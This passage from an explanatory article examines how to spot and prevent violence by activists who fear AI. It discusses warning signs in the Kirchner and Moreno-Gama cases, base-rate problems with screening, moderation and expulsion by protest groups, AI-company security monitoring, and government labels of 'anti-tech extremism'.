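| Fixation | Visible: friends found him frantic and depressed | Partly visible: he wrote about extinction online, but few people could have seen any decline |
| Identification | Weak: he said he would die for the cause, as peaceful activists also do | Visible: he reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives |
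| Novel aggression | Visible: he allegedly punched Hall | None reported |
| Energy burst | None reported | Hindsight: alleged preparations in the last weeks |
| Leakage | Disputed: OpenAI told staff he had expressed interest in harming them, but Stop AI knew of no specific threat | Ambiguous: the "Luigi'ing" remark |
| Last resort | Visible to Hall: he allegedly said the nonviolence ship had sailed | Hindsight: the document titled "Your Last Warning" |
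| Direct threat | None known | None known before the attack |

Most of the evidence against Moreno-Gama, which now looks overwhelming, was not visible before the attack. There is no public report that anyone warned the police about him. He sent his email to his former college only on the day of the attack, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone read it in time.

The clearest advance sign was the "Luigi'ing" remark, which Moreno-Gama reportedly made in a podcast interview months before the attack, according to Lubrano. The remark arguably combined two warning signs, since it held up an accused killer as a model and hinted at violence. But he didn't say he planned to do anything himself, and plenty of people make similar remarks. Lubrano quotes an online comment, posted after the attack, that "this should be a nightly occurrence." A stranger listening to the podcast could hardly have distinguished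 Moreno-Gama from the many people who talk like that and do nothing. Someone who also knew that he had sought treatment for psychosis would have had much more reason to ask him what he meant.

Kirchner showed more warning signs in advance than the man prosecutors have charged with attempted murder, yet he is not known to have attacked an AI company or its staff. He may never have been dangerous, or he may have been dangerous and changed his mind, perhaps because his colleagues raised the alarm, which would be another example of Meloy's paradox.

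### Why some signs are better than others

A warning sign is useful if it is much more common among people who will attempt violence than among people who won't. Suppose two activists in a movement of 10,000 will attempt violence, and 9,000 of the activists, including those two, believe that AI may cause human extinction. Learning that an activist holds this belief raises the chance that they will attempt violence from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,500, which is too small a change to be useful.

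Now suppose that ten of the peaceful activists and one of the dangerous ones have recently hit somebody for the first time. Learning that about a person raises the chance that they are dangerous to 1 in 11. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rare sign can matter even though most people who show it are not dangerous.

Being willing to go to jail is also a poor warning sign of violence. It is common among peaceful protesters, as the mass arrests at abortion clinics showed, and someone preparing an attack usually needs secrecy.

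Anger at an AI company is far too common among activists to be a warning by itself, but a friend should pay more attention if the anger is growing or turning into contempt. Clemmow and colleagues compared their survey with records on 125 lone actors and found that the lone actors were more likely to have shown escalating anger, to have recently lost a job and to have a criminal record. Ordinary people were more likely to say that someone had disrespected them, or that they had money or relationship problems. This is partly because ordinary people could report their own troubles, while researchers knew only what had reached the public record about the lone actors.

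Three signs deserve more weight:

- **New aggression** stands out in groups that forbid violence, because it breaks a rule that nearly everyone else keeps. The research behind it is thin, though. It separated school shooters from students who only made threats in a small German sample that Meloy studied, but it did not stand out in the comparisons of terrorists with other extremists.
- **Seeking a weapon** can be part of pathway behavior, which has some of the best evidence. Owning a gun means little in the United States, where tens of millions of people do. It means much more if someone who has always pledged nonviolence suddenly wants one, especially after a quarrel about tactics.
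- **Last-resort talk** was more common among attackers both in the sovereign-citizen study and among the 56 North Americans. "We only have two years" is a prediction that many peaceful activists make. "Nothing else will work, so somebody has to do it now" rules out every alternative to violence.

Two of these signs together are a stronger warning than either alone. Kirchner, for example, allegedly showed new aggression and last-resort talk within a day of each other.

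### Why screening a movement would fail

Suppose someone invented a much better test than the TRAP-18 and used it on all 10,000 activists. It catches 90 percent of the people who will attempt violence and correctly clears 95 percent of the rest. The results would be:

- dangerous people flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- harmless people flagged: 9,998 × 0.05 = 499.9

The test flags about 502 people, of whom about two are dangerous. A flagged person is 18 times as likely to be dangerous as the average activist, but the chance is only about 1 in 280. The police would have to investigate 500 harmless people, many of whom would be justifiably angry. There would still be a 19 percent chance that the test had missed at least one of the two dangerous activists.

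Even a more accurate test would flag mostly harmless people. A test that cleared 99 percent of harmless people would still flag about 100 of them, and one that cleared 99.9 percent would flag about ten for every two dangerous people. No such test exists, and Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found no direct evidence of how many harmless people the current instruments flag. The assumption of two attackers in 10,000 may also be far too high. If there were only one in 100,000, the original test would flag about 5,000 people to find at most one attacker.

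The same test would be much more useful if it were used only on people whose friends or colleagues were already worried about them. Suppose concerns are raised about 40 activists, one of whom is dangerous. On average, the test would flag 0.9 dangerous people and about two harmless ones, so nearly a third of those flagged would be dangerous. An assessor can talk properly to three people, but not to 502. The real result would probably be worse, because harmless people who worry their friends are harder than the average activist to distinguish from dangerous people. The second dangerous person in this example also never comes to anyone's attention, much as Moreno-Gama apparently didn't.

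Warning signs are therefore a reason to talk to the person showing them, or to have someone trained assess that person. Neither step requires predicting an attack. A friend who hears last-resort talk can ask what the person means, whether they have thought about hurting someone, and what has changed. The answers may show that the person is exhausted or suicidal and needs a different kind of help.

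One conversation may not be enough, because the signs can change within days, as Kirchner's colleagues found. Someone who apologizes for a punch may still believe that violence is the only option left. No public account mentions a trained assessor speaking to Kirchner that week.

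## What can movements, companies and governments do?

Protest groups, AI companies and police have tried to prevent violence over AI. Nobody has measured whether these efforts worked, so the best evidence comes from other movements. Some measures are still worth taking because they do little harm to someone who turns out not to be dangerous.

### What moderators told Moreno-Gama

PauseAI and Stop AI both encountered Moreno-Gama online months before the attack on Altman's home, and both told him that talk of violence could get him banned. On December 3, 2025, he posted on PauseAI's Discord server that midnight was near and it was "time to actually act." According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. He also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about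 violence get me banned?" The Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman wrote that Stop AI told him "yes," and that the group says he then stopped using the forum.

These rules kept open calls for violence off both forums, as intended. The December message could have meant "write to your senator," and nobody could call the police about every post like it. The question on Stop AI's forum was more unusual. A moderator could have answered it and then asked him privately why he wanted to know, though there is no public sign that anyone asked. He might have said he was just checking the rules, or told the moderator, who shared his fears, what he was thinking.

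He went on writing elsewhere, publishing six long essays on his Substack newsletter between January and March, according to The Decoder. One of them praised a figure called the Warrior, who is willing to kill as well as die for his ideas. The warnings may have moved this kind of talk to a place where no moderator would see it, though he might have started a newsletter anyway.

PauseAI banned his account after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped after realizing that investigators might need them. Groups would do better to lock an account and keep a copy of its messages, because deleting them can destroy evidence, including evidence that would clear the group.

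PauseAI US tries to prevent violent talk. According to its statement about Kirchner, volunteers must sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. Organizers check protest signs, reject any with images such as blood, and forbid figurative language that someone could take as a threat. These rules probably spare AI company employees some fear. They can't stop an attacker, who could sign the agreement and carry an approved sign, but they make violent remarks easier to notice.

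### The dilemma of expulsion

Within about a week, Stop AI had blocked Kirchner's access to its money, called the police, expelled him, alerted AI companies and published his name. Refusing him the money was plainly right, since he had allegedly just hit someone over it, but the decision to expel him is harder to judge.

A group has to be able to remove a member who hits people. Hall had to be safe, and other members needed to see that the group would enforce its pledge of nonviolence. But an expelled member loses the people who might talk him out of an attack or notice that he was preparing one. The US Secret Service's 2018 guide to preventing school attacks warns that removing a student doesn't eliminate the risk, because former students have carried out several attacks. The gunman who killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018 had left the school about a year earlier.

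Jasko and colleagues found no sign that expulsion made extremists more violent, but nobody seems to have studied expulsion from peaceful groups.

A group can reduce the danger by ending someone's membership without ending all contact. It could take away the person's role, passwords and access to money, and ask one or two people they trust to keep calling. Those callers should feel safe doing it, and the victim of an assault should never have to be one of them. Stop AI did some of this, and members were still in touch with Kirchner the night before he disappeared. But losing his place in the group he had founded would have been painful however kindly they treated him.

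The public notice had a similar problem. It warned people whom Stop AI could not reach privately, but it also made it harder for Kirchner to come back by publicly stating that he might be dangerous. In its statement, the group tried to leave him a way back by telling him that its members cared about him. The statement ended with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One online critic called this ending inappropriate, because hundreds of people had spent that day afraid that Kirchner might hurt them. The critic was right about the slogan, because it sounded like a campaign message in the middle of an emergency. But it was sensible to tell Kirchner that he could still turn back, because last-resort thinking depends on the belief that it is too late for anything else.

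### Why friends hesitate to call the police

Research on lone actors found that friends and relatives are often the first to learn that someone intends violence, but many of them tell nobody. Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans (2016) studied a prevention program in Maryland and concluded that friends may be better placed than relatives, clergy or school counselors to notice early signs. The main reason people gave for not seeking help was fear of the consequences. A friend may worry about ending the friendship, getting an innocent person arrested or becoming a suspect.

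Paul Thomas and colleagues (2017) interviewed people in Britain about what they would do if someone close to them became involved in terrorism. Most saw reporting as a last step, after trying to talk to the person and then asking relatives or community figures for advice. They generally wanted to report face to face rather than through an anonymous hotline, and to know what would happen afterward. These were mostly answers about an imagined situation, and people might behave differently in a real one.

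In 1996, Theodore Kaczynski's brother David had to decide whether to report him. David feared that reporting him would lead to Theodore's execution, but that staying silent would let another bomb kill someone. He went to the FBI through a lawyer and asked it to keep his role secret. His name reached the press anyway, and prosecutors sought the death penalty until Theodore agreed to plead guilty. David's decision very probably saved lives, but the case also shows why relatives may distrust official promises.

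Activists have another reason to hesitate before calling the police, who may have arrested them at a protest, but Stop AI's members called anyway.

When a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, California law requires the psychotherapist to protect that person. The rule grew out of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 court decision in a case where a patient told a therapist that he planned to kill a young woman and then killed her. Friends generally have no such legal duty, but the rule is a sensible moral standard for them too, because the safety of a particular person or workplace under credible threat matters more than the friendship.

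If there is no clear threat, the best choice depends on what the friend knows. It helps to write down the person's exact words, separately from what the friend fears. Such a note might have prevented some of the confusion over what Kirchner had allegedly threatened.

### Programs that help people leave

People in the United States who want to help a friend without treating him as a criminal can call Parents for Peace, a nonprofit founded by relatives of extremists that runs a confidential helpline. In Germany, EXIT-Deutschland has helped people leave the far right since 2000 by talking with them about ideology and giving practical support, such as help finding work or a safe place to live. It says that few of its clients return to extremism, but these clients volunteered because they already wanted to leave, and many might have done so without help.

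Britain has a much larger system. Teachers, doctors and others refer people to a government program called Prevent. A panel can then offer a mentor or other support to those it thinks are at risk, through a voluntary scheme called Channel. Prevent received roughly 8,800 referrals in the year to March 2025, and Channel took on fewer than one in five. Critics say the program has made some Muslims afraid to speak openly at school.

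It has also failed to stop some people who later killed. Ali Harbi Ali went through Channel as a teenager, years before he murdered the member of Parliament David Amess in 2021. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, had been referred to Prevent three times, but officials closed the case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. Any attacks that mentors prevented would go unnoticed, so these failures don't show that Channel is useless. Few evaluations of such programs compare people who got help with similar people who didn't, so the programs' effect is unknown.

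No program seems to exist for people desperate about AI, and there are probably too few potential attackers to justify one. An existing program could still help if its staff understood the extinction argument well enough not to dismiss it. A counselor who tells a frightened activist that AI is harmless may quickly lose the activist's trust. The counselor can leave open whether AI is dangerous and talk about sleep, money, loneliness and why an attack wouldn't help.

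In 2025, however, the Trump administration cut staff and grants at the Department of Homeland Security office that funded many American prevention programs.

Treatment may not be enough either. According to his lawyer, Moreno-Gama was already seeing a psychiatrist, though it isn't publicly known whether he mentioned AI or violence in those sessions.

### Do hopeful messages help?

Stop AI softened its message under Hall, and PauseAI tells protesters in its code of conduct to talk about solutions. Health research suggests that talking about solutions helps get people to act. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) combined the results of many experiments that tested frightening messages, such as warnings about smoking or disease. The messages changed behavior most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. People who felt frightened and helpless tended to avoid the subject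 or deny the danger.

But the experiments were about habits such as smoking, not violence, and hopelessness was only weakly related to support for violence in the surveys by Tausch and colleagues. A hopeful message will therefore probably stop more members from becoming inactive than from turning to violence. It can also alienate people who think the group is playing down the truth, as Kirchner apparently thought. Leaders who change the message should explain why to members who liked the old one, and ask them what they think the new one leaves out.

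The hope a movement offers also has to be honest, and PauseAI US can point to actual meetings with legislators. Elmore was on the way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked, and then had to answer reporters' questions about the suspect. Activists can give this example to anyone who thinks violence would get AI risk taken more seriously.

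### Guards and threat monitoring at AI companies

Executive security was already growing before the attack on Altman's home. Fortune (2025) reported that after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, the security company Allied Universal said its business in round-the-clock guards grew by 30 percent in two months and requests for guards on trips rose by 300 percent. An executive at another security company told Dawn that there had been a "clear uptick" in demand from technology companies in recent months. Both companies profit from such fears and so have a reason to overstate demand, but it probably did grow.

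Guards can protect people. Altman's security staff put out the fire at his gate, and cameras recorded the attack. Five days later, on April 15, 2026, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed," according to records seen by The Wall Street Journal. He said he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence, but the guard had only moments to decide whether the man was a threat, a witness or someone who needed medical help.

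Guarding one target can also shift attacks to another. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. If Altman becomes hard to reach, an attacker might choose an engineer, a receptionist or a city councilman. Companies could reduce this risk by offering home-security advice to ordinary staff as well.

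Security guards also need protection, since they are often the first to meet an attacker. In late summer 2026, guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorized a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could live on $22 an hour in San Francisco.

Companies also try to learn about threats in advance, and in September 2026 this became controversial. Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He cited four main pieces of evidence:

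- A job posting from August sought an intelligence specialist to track and investigate threats. It listed activism alongside terrorism and crime.
- An Anthropic security manager said on a podcast that a monitoring service had warned the company an hour ahead that a protest would start early. Staff then took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance.
- Another manager said the goal was to become "predictive" and prevent threats.
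- Anthropic had reported a man to the police because he told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights."

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company had reported to police.

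This evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests and keeps records on some individuals, but not that it keeps files on peaceful activists. "Pre-crime," a term from science fiction, is Boguslaw's description and not Anthropic's, though Common Dreams' headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), could give readers the opposite impression. Any security team would want to know that a crowd was about to gather outside an executive's hotel. But the podcast example involved no violence, and the executive may have avoided only an unpleasant walk.

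The wording of the job posting is a bigger concern. An analyst whose job description puts activism beside terrorism has a reason to treat a protest as a threat. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, about a hundred people stood outside its offices to protest the race to build more powerful AI, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). The company had good reason to know they were coming, but it didn't need a file on each of them. It could say so publicly, and publish what behavior makes someone a person of interest, how long it keeps the records and how a person can challenge them. The First Amendment limits what governments can do to protesters but doesn't restrict private companies in the same way.

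The report about the rifle was reasonable, since almost anyone who heard such a statement would want the police to know. The man told the San Francisco Standard that he was "just fucking around," and police did not arrest him. Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing its policy. Withholding private chats until police get a warrant can protect users. But here the company had already accused the man, and without the messages the police could not judge for themselves how serious he had been.

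Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that companies face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He also said that growing hatred of AI companies will put them under pressure to report too many people. An outside threat assessor who could read the messages in confidence might reduce both risks.

### How AI leaders talk

After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives." He called people's fear of AI valid and asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric. He also withdrew the word "incendiary," which he had used to describe a New Yorker article about him. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the nation to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

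The way AI executives talk doesn't seem to have changed much since the attack. Days afterward, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference that if the company was right, AI would change the world "in a vast way," from business to how people relate to one another (Fortune, 2026). Veilleux-Lepage thinks such predictions can make vulnerable people desperate. Yet executives who believe that AI will disrupt the economy shouldn't hide it, since the public needs time to prepare. They could stop talking as if nobody had a choice, and name decisions that voters and legislators can still make.

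In August 2026, Amodei denied that executives' warnings were the main reason the public dislikes AI. He blamed "a crisis of trust," saying that ordinary people expect companies and governments to find new ways to cheat them. He had an interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic's own survey, which Abrams cites, found that only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Outside inspections and binding safety rules would give people better reasons for trust than gentler language, which won't fix the problem and might look like manipulation.

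### The new police category

In May 2026, WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. A New York intelligence bureau warned that disruption from AI in the next five years could fuel large protests that turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity." That term does not appear in any public DHS or FBI guide to domestic extremism.

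The reports appear to cover a lot of lawful behavior. According to Particle's *U.S. Intelligence Labels Anti‑AI Activism as Possible 'Anti‑Tech Violent Extremism'*, fusion centers were watching town halls, budget meetings and protests over data centers, and flagged photography and observation as possible warning signs. Someone planning sabotage might photograph a data center, but so might a journalist or a neighbor who wants to show the council how large it is.

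There is a good case for some monitoring. People have shot at a councilman's home and allegedly firebombed Altman's, and saboteurs have blacked out parts of Berlin. The Intercept described a fusion-center bulletin that mentioned both white supremacists agitating against data centers and an online discussion of how to attack the centers. Police who ignored such a discussion would be negligent. But the bulletin also cited a meme, and The Intercept found other versions of the meme online that were unrelated to targeting any particular data center.

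The foiled plot against the White House fight in June is weaker evidence for the new category than it first appears. According to a court document cited by Abrams, one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose complaints included data centers using up local water. Investigators would have had a better chance of noticing him by looking for people acquiring explosives than by looking for critics of technology.

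Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reported that critics fear the new category will turn peaceful opposition into a crime. They are partly worried about the current administration. WIRED connects the monitoring to a 2025 presidential memorandum on political violence, which lists anti-capitalism and "anti-Americanism" among the views behind such violence. An official could easily decide that someone who wants to ban an important American industry fits that description.

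Government monitoring of activists has gone wrong before. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general criticized the FBI for keeping some investigations of advocacy groups, including Greenpeace, open too long on weak grounds, and for filing cases about nonviolent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism." In 2012, Senate investigators reviewed more than a year of fusion-center reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist plot. Fusion centers may have improved since, but they have not shown that collecting more information about lawful protest helps.

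Monitoring could also silence the people most likely to report a dangerous friend. If PauseAI's members think the FBI is reading their forum to find extremists, they may avoid the police altogether. Agencies could instead give protest groups a named contact, explain what happens to a report, and promise not to use reports to collect membership lists.

### Lubrano's proposal

Lubrano proposes a four-part response. Researchers would first build a proper record of anti-technology attacks, partly by reclassifying old cases. Owners of power grids and data centers would make them more resilient, so that no single failure causes a wider breakdown. Companies, universities and governments would share intelligence to protect people whom extremists might target. Finally, authorities would dismantle violent networks while engaging with lawful critics instead of treating them as extremists.

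Spare capacity in the power grid may be the safest investment, because it limits the damage from storms and from sabotage by people of any ideology, without surveillance. However, it is expensive and does not protect local officials from attacks at home.

Lubrano's proposed database of attacks would also be useful. He and the agencies in WIRED's report both want a category for anti-technology violence, but his database would count attacks, while the agencies' label can extend to people who have done nothing illegal. Labeling only crimes would still help researchers see trends, with much less danger to protesters.

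Sharing intelligence about possible targets is harder to combine with engaging critics. An exchange used to warn a researcher about a stalker could also be used to tell an AI company which employees attend protests. Lubrano doesn't set out detailed rules for preventing this. Abrams partly addresses the problem by saying that intelligence agencies should concentrate on signs of violent intent and preparation and avoid wider surveillance. That would cover someone who threatens an executive or looks for a weapon, but not someone who thinks AI will cause human extinction or photographs a building.

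### Does repression make violence more likely?

Lubrano argues that ignoring or repressing people's concerns could increase extremism. He told Sharon Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence because nobody had listened to them, but their history is more mixed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers to the affected areas. In April of that year, defenders shot two Luddites dead at a mill in Yorkshire, and other Luddites murdered a mill owner later that month. After the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, the movement in Yorkshire largely collapsed. This brutal repression may have provoked the murder and then helped to end the violence.

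Research on more recent conflicts mostly supports Lubrano. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British crackdowns in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. They found that attacks clearly declined after only one, a large military operation, and that overall the crackdowns were more likely to have provoked violence than deterred it. Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) studied Israeli policy from 1987 to 2004 and found that Palestinian attacks tended to fall after conciliatory acts, while repressive acts either had no effect or were followed by more attacks.

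These were long conflicts in which armed groups had the support of whole communities, so soldiers who searched every house on a street could create hundreds of recruits. A few dozen activists against AI have no such support. The studies also can't fully establish that crackdowns caused the violence that followed, because governments crack down when they expect more violence. Tougher laws seem to have deterred some American environmental saboteurs. The evidence is best read as a warning against punishing many people for what a few have done, for example by watching everyone who attends a council meeting. It is not a reason to avoid arresting someone who throws a firebomb.

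The evidence on closed political channels is weaker. Abrams notes that only 17 percent of Americans in 2025 trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and that 31 percent trust it to regulate AI responsibly. But trust has been falling for decades, and Americans' support for political violence fell in 2026, so low trust alone evidently doesn't produce attacks.

Governments still have good reason to open those channels, because people affected by a technology deserve a say in it whether or not any of them might turn violent. Some technology executives object that new rules reward extremists, but dropping a good rule because someone threw a firebomb would also let the attacker decide policy. Legislators can avoid this by judging each proposal as they would have before the attack.

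Rules about data centers would do little for people who fear extinction. They want legislators to question AI companies about losing control of their systems, and to limit what the companies may build. Public hearings with a published timetable would give activists something to prepare for and show them that Congress was listening. But someone convinced that only a few months remain might see the hearings as one more delay.
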